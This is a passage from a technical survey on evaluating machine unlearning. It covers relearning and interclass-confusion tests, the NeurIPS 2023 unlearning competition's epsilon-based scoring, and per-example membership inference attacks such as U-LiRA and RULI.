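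Relearning time is the number of passes through the forget set that an unlearned network needs before its loss falls below a chosen threshold. It can identify methods that perform well only on accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues found that networks treated with gradient ascent or random relabelling quickly relearned a deleted class, which suggests that the networks had kept most of the information about it.

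But the result depends on the learning rate and the threshold, and Goel and colleagues point out that these may not suit every method equally. A badly damaged network may also relearn slowly without having forgotten anything in particular. The measure detects little when the forget set is a random sample, because the retrained network already classifies most of it correctly. The result also depends on the attack. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Bad Teacher reduced accuracy on one deleted class to zero. One relearning attack raised it to 96% and another to only 28%.

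### Planting mistakes to see whether they disappear

Goel and colleagues wanted a test that an unlearned network could pass only by losing something specific to the forget set. In their Interclass Confusion test, the tester swaps the labels of pictures from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, before training the original model. The mislabelled pictures become the forget set. A network that has unlearned them should stop confusing cats with dogs, both on those pictures and on new ones. Kurmanji and colleagues later used a small version of this test to evaluate SCRUB.

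The test doesn't require the unlearned network to resemble one particular retrained network. Unlike membership attacks, it also checks whether the deleted data still affects the network's predictions for pictures it was never trained on.

Goel and colleagues unlearned only part of a 110-layer network to check how sensitive the test was. Their two methods freeze the early layers and either retrain the last *k* layers from scratch on the retain set or fine-tune them. When the forget set was a whole class, retraining just the last layer matched a fully retrained network on every measure. In the cats-and-dogs test, retraining just the last layer left much of the confusion in place, and the confusion decreased gradually as they retrained more layers.

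The last layer only weighs features that earlier layers have computed. For the network to label a particular cat "dog", the earlier layers had to learn something that set it apart from other cats. They still pass on those features when a new last layer is trained on correct labels. Deleting a whole class hides the problem because no retained picture carries that label, so the new last layer is not trained to predict it, whatever the earlier layers contain. Changing only the last layer can work if the earlier layers never depended on the deleted data, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment with a network trained on public images.

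Goel and colleagues also argued that an unlearning method may have to teach the network something new. If half the pictures in each of two classes have the wrong label, the original model does little better than guessing on new pictures. The correctly labelled half is enough to train a good classifier, so to match a retrained model, the unlearning method must teach the original model a distinction it never learned. A method that doesn't use the retain set has no obvious way to do that.

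Nobody knows what score should count as a pass, since even a retrained network confuses some cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues also say that passing does not prove complete unlearning. The tester has to corrupt the data before training, so the test can assess a method but not an already deployed model.

### Why a common benchmark took so long

Researchers had not agreed on what should count as a good benchmark result. Kurmanji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field still lacked a well-established definition of unlearning, and therefore well-established measures. No single ranking can suit every purpose either, because researchers want high error on the forget set when removing biases but moderate error when protecting privacy.

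Computing time was another obstacle. Fan and colleagues took 43 minutes to retrain one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At that speed, retraining 100 networks for each of ten forget sets would take 30 days. Strong attacks can take even longer. For one of their attacks, Kurmanji and colleagues trained 256 networks and ran each unlearning method on 10,000 forget sets per network. That is 2.56 million runs per method, or about a month of computing if each run takes one second.

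The methods also differ in what they require. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that earlier methods needed the retain set, the forget set or both. SISA has to control training from the start. One version of Amnesiac unlearning needs a record of the weight changes from every training batch, so that it can subtract those from batches containing deleted data. A benchmark that supplies only a finished network and its training data has to leave out SISA and this version of Amnesiac unlearning.

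Another version of Amnesiac relabels the forget set at random. Chundawat and colleagues compared Bad Teacher with that version, while Goel and colleagues tested the one that subtracts the updates made on batches containing forgotten data. When Goel and colleagues deleted a whole class, every batch contained some of it, and the resulting network got 74% of test pictures wrong, compared with 80% for random guessing among the five classes. A reader who sees "Amnesiac" in both papers could easily mistake these for results on the same algorithm.

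Researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. Kurmanji and colleagues chose separate settings for their method, SCRUB, in each of 12 combinations of network, dataset and deletion, but ran fine-tuning for ten passes at one fixed learning rate. Settings can matter more than the choice of method. Fine-tuning gave a forget-set error of 0.6% in Fan and colleagues' main comparison, but 11.4% in another of their experiments on the same task. The target was 5.2% in both.

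Published code didn't always make methods comparable. Goel and colleagues could not run Fisher scrubbing or its successor on the full CIFAR-10 because both methods needed too much memory. When they applied the code to networks trained with their own procedure, the results were close to random. They therefore used the inventors' small dataset and training procedure for those two methods.

### How much has changed

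The complaint still largely holds. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises evaluators for relying on average results, testing mostly random samples and making incomplete comparisons with retraining. Its attack, which examines each example separately, succeeded more often against leading methods than earlier attacks had.

Researchers also still introduce new measures along with new methods. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports Fan and colleagues' average gap, which allows some comparison with older work. But it also adds a relearning measure that its own method is designed to do well on. Language-model researchers now have several shared benchmarks, but these don't agree with one another either.

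## The 2023 NeurIPS competition: one task and one score

The 2023 competition tested every algorithm on the same model and forget set and scored them all the same way. NeurIPS (2023), the machine-learning conference that hosted it, called it the first unlearning competition and hoped it would provide the standard evaluation the field lacked. It ran on Kaggle, a data-science contest website, from September 11 to November 30. Triantafillou and colleagues, who organised it and later analysed the leading entries, counted 1,338 participants from 72 countries and 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams.

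### The task

The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to sort face photographs from the CASIA-SURF dataset into ten age groups. This original model classified 98.98% of the training photographs and 96.43% of the test photographs correctly. The forget set was about 2% of the training data. No person's training photographs were split between the forget set and the retain set. The age groups were very unequal in size, and the forget set came from only two of them, mostly from the largest.

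Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models. The organisers kept the details of their attacks secret so that teams would not design algorithms to defeat those particular attacks. Each submission had to unlearn 512 times within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run. The organisers set this limit at roughly 20% of the time needed for retraining. They rejected slower algorithms but gave no extra credit for finishing sooner.

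Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard while they worked. For the final ranking, the organisers drew a new forget set at random, so a team could not win by tuning its algorithm to the people in the first one.

### Estimating ε from an attacker's mistakes

The (ε, δ) definition applies to every set of models, including the set an attacker labels "retrained", so the attacker's success rate gives an estimate of ε.

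Suppose an attacker gives that label to 80% of the retrained models and 10% of the unlearned ones, a ratio of eight. With $\delta = 0$, the definition allows a ratio of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so ε must be at least $\log 8$, or about 2.08.

The general formula uses two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attacker calls retrained, here 0.10. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that the attacker calls unlearned, here 0.20.

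$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

In the example, the left-hand term is $\log(0.90/0.20) = 1.50$ and the right-hand term is $\log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08$. The estimate is the larger of the two because the definition must hold for both the models labelled "unlearned" and those labelled "retrained". An attacker who tosses a coin has error rates of 0.5 for both, which gives an estimate of zero.

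A poor attacker also gives a low estimate, whatever the quality of the unlearning. The organisers therefore looked for the best attacker they could find for each photograph in the forget set, in four steps:

1. Show the photograph to N unlearned models and N retrained ones, and record the probability $p$ that each model gives to the correct age group.
2. Convert each probability to $\log(p/(1-p))$. This spreads out values close to 1, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and it brings the distribution closer to a bell curve.
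3. Try many rules for guessing which kind of model produced a given value, and calculate the error rates of each rule.
4. Turn each pair of error rates into an ε and keep the largest.

Some of the rules use one threshold and label everything on one side of it "unlearned". Others use two thresholds and assign everything between them to whichever distribution has the sharper peak. Triantafillou and colleagues found that they needed both kinds. If the unlearned models' values all lie close to 5 while the retrained models' values range from 2 to 8, no single threshold separates them well. An attacker who guesses "unlearned" for anything between 4 and 6 will do much better.

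This is a per-example attack, since each photograph gets its own rule. The organisers chose it because photographs differ in difficulty. A confidence of 90% may be normal for one face and suspiciously high for another, and pooling the photographs would hide the difference. They compared outputs instead of weights because a network has too many weights to compare practically.

The number of models limits how large a finite ε the test can measure. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the largest finite ε is about $\log 511$, or 6.2. If a rule made no mistakes, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one of its two error rates was zero, they discarded the rule, because they thought such results came from having too few models.

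Small samples can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Suppose the six highest values for a photograph happen to come from five unlearned models and one retrained model. A threshold just below those six values can give an ε of $\log 5$, or about 1.6, even if unlearning and retraining produce identical distributions. An attacker who tries many thresholds is likely to find some that give a high ε by chance.

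Triantafillou and colleagues tested how much this mattered by choosing the rules on one set of models and measuring their error rates on another. Forgetting quality rose somewhat, as expected, but the ranking of the algorithms stayed the same. The method is therefore better suited to comparing algorithms than to measuring how well a company has protected one person's photograph.

### From ε to a score

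The organisers sorted the ε values into bins of width 0.5 and gave each photograph a number of points that halves from one bin to the next:

$$\mathcal{H}(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{2^{\,n(\varepsilon)}}$$

Here $n(\varepsilon)$ is the number of the bin. Triantafillou and colleagues number the bins from 1 in their text, but they define $n$ as ε/0.5 rounded down, which starts at 0 and would give the best photographs two points each. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), which the organisers wrote before the contest, settles the matter. Bin 1 covers values from 0 up to 0.5 and is worth one point, so the formula needs an extra 1:

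$$n(\varepsilon) = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon}{0.5} \right\rfloor + 1$$

Starting from 0 would double every score without changing the ranking.

| ε | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 to 6.5 | 13 | 0.0002 |

The photograph with an ε of 2.08 falls in bin 5 and earns 0.0625 points. Forgetting quality, $\mathcal{F}$, is the average number of points over the forget set. The final score adjusts it for any loss of accuracy:

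$$\text{Score} = \mathcal{F} \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

In an invented example, the four photographs in a forget set have ε values of 0.3, 0.8, 2.08 and 4.1. They score 1, 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.004 points, so $\mathcal{F}$ is 0.392. If the unlearned models average 97% accuracy on the retain set and 94% on the test set, and the retrained models average 99% and 96%, the final score is 0.392 × 0.980 × 0.979, or 0.376.

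In that example, almost all the points come from the two photographs that the algorithm forgot best. An algorithm can therefore score well while leaving some people exposed. If half the photographs in the forget set have an ε of 0.3 and the other half an ε of 6, close to the highest value the test can record, $\mathcal{F}$ is 0.50. An algorithm that gives every photograph an ε of 1.2 scores only 0.25, although many people would prefer it for protecting privacy. The organisers considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead, but decided against it because many algorithms are about equally bad in the worst case, so this score would hardly have distinguished between them.

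Actual scores in the competition were low. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, describes the entry that finished eighth. It averaged about 0.094, roughly double the fine-tuning baseline's 0.046. For comparison, an algorithm that left every photograph with an ε between 2 and 2.5, and lost no accuracy, would score 0.0625. The eighth-placed team's models were therefore still far from indistinguishable from retrained ones.

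### How many models the test needs

One estimate of $\mathcal{F}$ requires N unlearned and N retrained models. To see how much the estimate varies by chance, the tester has to repeat the procedure. Triantafillou and colleagues compared several ways of repeating it, with N = 1,024 and 20 repeats.

The "Full" setup trains new original and retrained models for every repeat, which is the most statistically reliable method but takes by far the most compute. "Reuse-N-N" trains 1,024 models of each kind once and reuses them in all 20 repeats, rerunning only the unlearning algorithm. "Reuse-N-1" also starts every unlearning run from the same original model. Bootstrapping draws random samples from a fixed pool of 8,192 models of each kind.

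| Setup | Original models | Retrained models | Total trained from scratch | Unlearning runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 40,960 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,025 | 20,480 |
| Competition | 1 | 512 | 513 | 512 |

The competition used Reuse-N-1 with N = 512 and no repeats. If the 56 seconds allowed for each run were a fifth of the retraining time, one processor would need about 40 hours to train 513 models and more than four months for the Full setup.

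Full, Reuse-N-N and bootstrapping gave similar estimates and ranked the algorithms in the same order. This matters for a standard test because Reuse-N-N trains only a twentieth as many models as Full. However, Reuse-N-1, the setup that had decided the prizes, underestimated the forgetting quality of the winning entry, by the team Fanchuan.

Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that this is because Fanchuan's algorithm adds no noise. When every unlearning run starts from the same original model, the algorithm itself has to create the variation that different random seeds produce among retrained models. The definition of unlearning doesn't require the algorithm to do this. Original models also vary from one training run to the next, so an algorithm with no randomness of its own could still produce the right distribution from them.

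Ahn and colleagues saw this effect as entrants. They reset some of the network's layers before fine-tuning and compared two ways of choosing which layers to reset. Choosing at random raised the score from 0.050 to 0.062. Choosing by Fisher information, which should find the layers that matter most, lowered it slightly to 0.049. They explain that the Fisher method picked the same layers in every run, so the 512 results were too alike. A careful choice of layers could therefore lower a team's score even if each model had forgotten more.

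Tests of language models can have the same weakness, because evaluators often start from a single published model. For its language-model experiments, *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) trained several starting models with the same recipe as the published one.

### Erase, then repair

Most of the leading entries first damage the original model in a way that should remove the forget set's influence, then train it on the retain set to restore its accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues call these phases "erase" and "repair". The repair phase can also contribute to erasing, since training on the retain set can make a network forget other data.

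*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) gave the top seven entries descriptive names, which later papers may use instead of the team names.

| Rank | Team | Descriptive name | Erase | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanchuan | Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | Push predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities, then make them unlike predictions on retained photographs | Train on the retain set after each round of the second erase step |
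| 2 | Kookmin | Masked-Small-Gradients | Reset the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients under the NegGrad+ loss | Train on the retain set, changing the other convolutional weights at a tenth of the rate |
| 3 | Seif | Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | Add noise to the convolutional weights | Train on the retain set, giving the largest age group 20 times the weight of the others |
| 4 | Sebastian | Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | Reset the smallest 99% of weights | Train on the retain set and match how uncertain the original model was |
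| 5 | toshi_k & marvelworld | Convolution-Transpose | Transpose the convolutional weights | Train on the retain set |
| 6 | Amnesiacs | Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | Reset the first and last layers | Imitate the original model on validation photographs, then train on the retain set |
| 7 | Sun | Repeated-Noise-Injection | Reset the last layer, then repeatedly add noise to random layers | Train on the retain set between and after the additions of noise |
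| 8 | Forget | None | Reset random layers | Imitate the original model on slightly noisy retained photographs, and repeat the cycle |

Only the top two entries use the forget set. The others erase in the same way no matter who asked for deletion, and the deleted people affect the result only because their photographs are left out of the repair data. This resembles partial retraining. During repair, the network relearns whatever it can from the remaining photographs, but it should not recover details that depended on the deleted ones.

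Choosing how much of the network to erase is difficult. When Ahn and colleagues doubled the share they reset in one step, from 10% to 20%, their score fell from 0.068 to 0.066. Resetting about the same total share in two steps, with a repair after each, raised it to 0.084. Adding a third cycle and leaving the final layer and certain connecting layers alone raised it to 0.097.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tested whether teams' ideas could be combined. They replaced the repair phases of Kookmin and Fanchuan with Seif's, keeping the average learning rate the same. Kookmin's score improved slightly and Fanchuan's got worse. Fanchuan's algorithm alternates between erasing and repairing, which may make it less stable when the size of the repair steps varies. The researchers did not retune either combination, so better results may be possible.

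### How the entries compared

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues reran seven of the top eight entries in the Full setup, omitting the fifth-placed one because they could not reproduce it. They compared the seven entries with fine-tuning and five published methods: NegGrad+, SCRUB, random relabelling, SalUn and sparsity-based fine-tuning.

Several entries beat all the published methods on both forgetting quality and the final score. Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting quality. Most entries also train on the retain set, so their advantage over fine-tuning presumably comes largely from damaging the model before this training.

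Sebastian's entry, which resets 99% of the weights, had the best forgetting quality but lost the most when the score took accuracy into account. SCRUB kept high accuracy on both the retain and test sets but forgot poorly by this measure. Kookmin's and Seif's entries did well on the retain set but less well on the test set, a difference that a retain-set score alone would not show.

The entry called Forget had the second-best forgetting quality, although it had finished eighth in the competition. Unlike other leading entries, it also left very few photographs with an ε above 4, so it may suit an operator who cares most about the worst-protected people. This does little to raise its score, because lowering a photograph's ε from 6 to 4 adds less than 0.004 points.

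#### Comparison with older measures

Retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 93.6% for models after fine-tuning. This 8-point accuracy gap is consistent with fine-tuning's low forgetting quality. For the other algorithms, however, the two measures often gave different results, and several algorithms with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting quality.

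The accuracy gap does not measure differences in a model's confidence about individual photographs, which a per-example attack can use. Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the gap is a poor substitute for a test of indistinguishability, though it may be enough for other purposes.

The retrained model's 85.6% accuracy on the forget set is also well below the original model's 96.4% on the test set, probably because the test set contains other photographs of people in the training data, whereas the retrained model has never seen anyone in the forget set. Using test accuracy as the target for the forget set would therefore have made the target about 11 points too high.

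Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a simple membership inference attack, which applies one classifier to the losses of all the photographs. They measured how much its accuracy differed between unlearned and retrained models. The competition entries again did better than fine-tuning, but Sebastian's no longer stood out. The results varied too much between runs to support a firm ranking, even with 500 models of each kind.

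### A second dataset

To see whether the methods worked beyond one set of faces, Triantafillou and colleagues also tested them on FEMNIST, a collection of letters and digits handwritten by many people. They kept the task as similar as possible to the first one, using 30,400 images, the same number as in CASIA-SURF. The forget set contained all 467 images by certain writers, and the retain set contained 23,853 images. The network was again a ResNet-18, but it had to distinguish 62 characters instead of ten age groups.

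They ran the methods with their old settings and again after light tuning, trying three values for each of three settings. Only some of the competition entries still beat the published methods. Sebastian's method was by far the best with its old settings. After light tuning, random relabelling overtook several entries.

Fanchuan's winning algorithm transferred badly to another dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rates for it, and none worked well. The weights in Seif's repair phase were written for ten age groups of particular sizes, so the phase could not transfer in full and they replaced it with ordinary training. More extensive tuning might make either method work, but a company with a new dataset would have to do that tuning and evaluate each setting it tried.

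Cadet and colleagues also found the competition's best method less reliable on other datasets and networks.

### Tuning and cost

The comparison with published methods somewhat favoured the competition entries. Entrants had spent up to 11 weeks improving their algorithms against this score, while SCRUB and SalUn had been developed with other measures in mind. Triantafillou and colleagues tried to compensate by tuning the published methods on the competition score, with up to 27 settings for each and ten evaluations per setting. That is more tuning than most researchers give rival methods, but far less work than the entrants had done. The results are good evidence that the entries are better at matching retrained models on this task, but they don't show that the entries would be better at other tasks, such as removing the effects of mislabelled data.

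The computation the test requires is a more basic problem. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if an operator has to evaluate an approximate method each time, and the evaluation takes more computation than retraining, there is no reason to use the method. Even the competition's low-compute setup required 512 retrained models, any one of which would have met the deletion request.

An operator could instead evaluate an algorithm once and then use it for many requests. Suppose each unlearning run takes 20% of the retraining time. The competition's test then takes as much computing time as about 615 retrainings, and each later request saves 0.8 of a retraining, so the operator recovers the time spent on the test after about 770 requests. This saving depends on the algorithm performing as well on later forget sets as on the one in the test, and the FEMNIST results give some reason to doubt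 that it would on different data.

The organisers released their scoring code, which saves the retrained models so that later users of the same machine don't have to train them again. Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues explain in *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition* that anyone who wants the photographs must first sign a licence agreement. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reports that licensing restrictions made the dataset inaccessible, and applies the score to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 instead, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on the competition leaderboard. Other researchers still compare distributions but use a different test. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), every approximate method tested could be distinguished from retraining at ε = 0.

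## Attacks fitted to each forgotten example

Most early tests of unlearning used a population attack, which applies one decision rule to every example. This rule is weak because some examples are easier to learn than others, as the competition's organisers recognised. A model can be highly confident about a picture because the picture was in its training data or just because it is easy.

This example uses two invented pictures and the competition's score, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability a model gives to the right answer. The scores vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.

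| Picture | Average score, never seen | Average score, unlearned | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Easy | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Unlearning left each picture's score 2 points too high. An attacker with a separate threshold for each picture guesses correctly 84% of the time. The best single threshold is right only 68% of the time, because the easy picture usually scores higher in a model that has never seen it than the hard picture does after unlearning.

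### How U-LiRA works

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2024, introduced a per-example attack called U-LiRA. It adapts LiRA, a likelihood ratio attack on ordinary models, to unlearning. The attacker trains "shadow models" on data of their own choosing, so they know which of these models saw a given picture. The attack on one picture has five steps:

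1. Train a shadow model on data that includes the picture, then apply the unlearning algorithm to remove it.
2. Train another shadow model on the same data without the picture.
3. Record the score that each model gives to the picture's correct label.
4. Repeat this many times, then fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the retrained ones.
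5. Query the model under attack, and see which curve its score $s$ fits better.

The last step uses the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $s$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the unlearned ($u$) and retrained ($r$) models. The attacker guesses "deleted" if the ratio is above 1.

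Suppose the model under attack gives the hard picture's correct label a probability of 92.4%, which is a score of 2.5. At 2.5, the unlearned curve, centred at 3, has a height of 0.352, and the retrained curve, centred at 1, has a height of 0.130. The ratio is 2.7, so the attacker puts the probability of deletion at 2.7/(2.7 + 1), or 73%. If the model gives the easy picture the same score, the ratio is only 0.007, and the attacker is almost certain that the model was never trained on it.

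By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can detect more than a likelihood ratio test with the same rate of false alarms. This applies to the ratio for the whole model, which nobody can calculate for a network with millions of weights. Hayes and colleagues therefore use a single score and assume that it follows a bell curve. The attacker also needs to run the shadow models through the same unlearning algorithm as the model under attack. Because this fits U-LiRA to each algorithm, *WARP* (2025) describes it as effectively an adaptive attack.

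### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, so each picture was in the training data of about 128 networks. The networks averaged only 73% accuracy on the test set, because they had half the usual data and no data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures).

For each network, the researchers drew 40 forget sets of 200 pictures from a single class and ran the unlearning algorithm on each. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. For every picture in the class, they had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never been trained on it.

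They compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack they tried, which came from Kurmanji and colleagues. In that attack, the tester trains a classifier on a target model's outputs for half of the forgotten and unseen pictures, then measures its accuracy on the other half. This gave the population attack an advantage, since U-LiRA had to rely on shadow models instead of training on the target model's outputs.

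Without unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. Against SCRUB and sparsity-based fine-tuning, the two best methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population attack scored 55%, U-LiRA would score about 60% to 65%. Both methods therefore gave protection, but much less than the older population attack suggested.

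The two attacks ranked the algorithms in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses this result to justify cheaper attacks for checking only whether a change improves a method. Cheaper attacks are reasonable for a rough comparison, but they may miss important differences. In the NeurIPS competition, for example, the entry with the best forgetting quality did not stand out under a population attack.

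#### When the bell curve fits badly

U-LiRA can fail even when unlearning has left a clear trace. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' scores form two separate humps, with almost the same mean and variance as the retrained models' single hump. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. An attack that used kernel density estimation to follow the shape of the scores was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 picture with lopsided scores, switching to this attack raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

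### Results on a language model

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 examples they had written for the test: 100 random strings, 100 that revealed invented personal details such as a salary, and 100 that gave false answers, including that the moon is made partly of cheese. They checked that the model had memorised all 300, then tried to unlearn one group at a time, using either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on the other data.

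U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the personal details and false answers. For the random strings, it dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning but rose to 100% in later passes. The model had begun to assign the deleted strings much lower probabilities than a model that had never seen them would. The same overshooting exposed deleted pictures in Kurmanji and colleagues' tests of SCRUB.

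The test used only ten shadow models of each kind, and the researchers made sure the model memorised the examples. It shows that two simple methods failed on memorised text, but it doesn't give a typical failure rate for language models.

The researchers then tried to design an unlearning method that would defeat their own attack. They used gradient ascent on the random strings and stopped training on each string once its probability had fallen to the average for models that had never seen it. The probabilities of many strings kept falling anyway, because unlearning the remaining strings affected them too. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

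### Examples that become easier to identify

Hayes and colleagues tested each of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in the chosen class on 100 target models that had unlearned it. They compared how confident the attacker was, before and after unlearning, that the picture had been in the training data. SCRUB and sparsity-based fine-tuning reduced the risk for most pictures, but every method they tested made some pictures easier to identify as training data than before unlearning.

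Whether an attacker can identify someone may also depend on a random seed. In another experiment, the researchers made 100 models that had unlearned the same picture with SCRUB and differed only in the order of the training batches. U-LiRA's average confidence that the picture had been in the training data was above 90%, but its prediction was wrong for ten of the models.

#### People who did not ask for deletion

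Unlearning can also make retained examples easier to identify. U-LiRA's confidence rose for over half of the retained pictures after SCRUB or sparsity-based fine-tuning, and for nearly 70% after NegGrad+. The NegGrad+ result is stronger evidence, because random changes alone would raise confidence for about half of the pictures.

Hayes and colleagues think this happens because many algorithms keep training on the retain set, which makes the network fit those pictures even more closely. They suggest using differentially private training for this step.

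Exact unlearning doesn't remove the problem. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), researchers removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures most at risk from membership inference and trained new models on the rest. Pictures that had been safe became exposed, and the removal was less than a sixth as effective as expected. This matters for unlearning because people who learn that their data is at high risk may be the most likely to request its deletion. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that deleting a random tenth of the data and retraining also left many of the retained pictures more exposed.

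The result of a privacy test can therefore go out of date. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) warns, in discussing tests of whether data is anonymous under European guidelines, that a result that looks safe may no longer hold once the data changes. An operator who tests only the forget set would not notice that this had happened.

### RULI: separating privacy from closeness to retraining

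U-LiRA uses one test for two questions. A person who withdraws wants to know whether an attacker can tell that the company once used their data, while a researcher may want to know whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) introduced RULI, a framework that tests these separately.

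Suppose an algorithm lowers the model's confidence in every picture of a class, including pictures the model never trained on. A retrained model gives one of these unseen pictures a score of 4, but the unlearned model gives it a 3. If the unlearned model also gives similar deleted pictures a 3, an attacker who sees only that model can't tell which pictures it once trained on. The deletion is private, even though the model clearly differs from a retrained one.

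For the privacy test, RULI therefore adds another group of shadow models. They never saw the picture, but they have been through the unlearning algorithm to remove other data. The two likelihood ratios are

$$\Lambda_{\text{privacy}} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{picture unlearned})}{p(s \mid \text{never seen, other data unlearned})}$$

$$\Lambda_{\text{closeness}} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{picture unlearned})}{p(s \mid \text{retrained without the picture})}$$

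In the privacy test, $s$ always comes from an unlearned model. In the closeness test, it comes from an unlearned model if the picture was deleted and from a retrained model if it was never in the training data. RULI also uses kernel density estimation instead of assuming bell curves.

#### Choosing vulnerable examples

Naderloui and colleagues also argue that random forget sets make unlearning look safer than it is, since most pictures in a typical dataset are hard to identify as training data even before unlearning. They used ordinary LiRA to find 600 CIFAR-10 training pictures that the attack could easily recognise as such, and 600 that it could not. They put both kinds in the forget set but attacked only the easily recognised ones.

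The table below gives the attack's accuracy and its true positive rate, which is the share of deleted pictures it identifies while mistaking 1% of unseen pictures for deleted ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy and a 1% true positive rate.

| Method | Accuracy, random pictures | True positives, random pictures | Accuracy, vulnerable pictures | True positives, vulnerable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
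| Sparsity-based fine-tuning | 48.0% | 1.0% | 53.4% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8% | 3.0% | 68.3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 54.8% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 18.5% |

SCRUB and gradient ascent had almost the same accuracy gap in the vulnerable test, 7.5 and 7.75 points, but the attack identified nearly three times as many deleted pictures after gradient ascent. The true positive rates are rough because they are measured at a 1% false positive rate, which is only two or three of the few hundred unseen pictures.

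For most methods, the vulnerable pictures were harder to protect when the forget set also contained safe ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because unlearning averages its updates over a batch, so safe pictures dilute the correction for vulnerable ones. They have not tested this explanation.

#### Comparison with U-LiRA

The choice of pictures affected the results more than the choice of attack. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA and tested it and their new attack, RULI, on SCRUB, averaging over ten runs. On random pictures from one class, U-LiRA identified 1.1% of the deleted pictures and RULI 1.7%, again with 1% false positives. On vulnerable pictures, U-LiRA identified 8.6% and RULI 11.8%.

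Against sparsity-based fine-tuning, U-LiRA was slightly more accurate than RULI on the vulnerable pictures (55.7% compared with 54.4%). But RULI's closeness test was right 81.1% of the time. An attacker who had only the unlearned model could learn little, yet the model treated the deleted pictures very differently than a retrained model would. If a benchmark reported only one of these numbers, the method would look good or bad depending on which it was.

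RULI also found damage to retained pictures that didn't show in overall accuracy. A retrained network classified 96.2% of the retained vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the four unlearning methods averaged 64.7%. Sparsity-based fine-tuning managed only 45.1%, although it classified 94.8% of the whole retain set correctly. It may resist the attack partly because it forgets unusual pictures in general.

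Naderloui and colleagues applied the same approach to short word sequences in two small language models. After unlearning with one method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences with 1% false positives. They say that training enough shadow models may be impractical for large commercial language models.

### Attackers who also saw the original model

RULI's attacker can query only the unlearned model. But if the original model was publicly available, someone may have saved its outputs before the deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) introduced an attack that compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning. In several cases, this attack identified deleted examples better than an ordinary attack on the original model.

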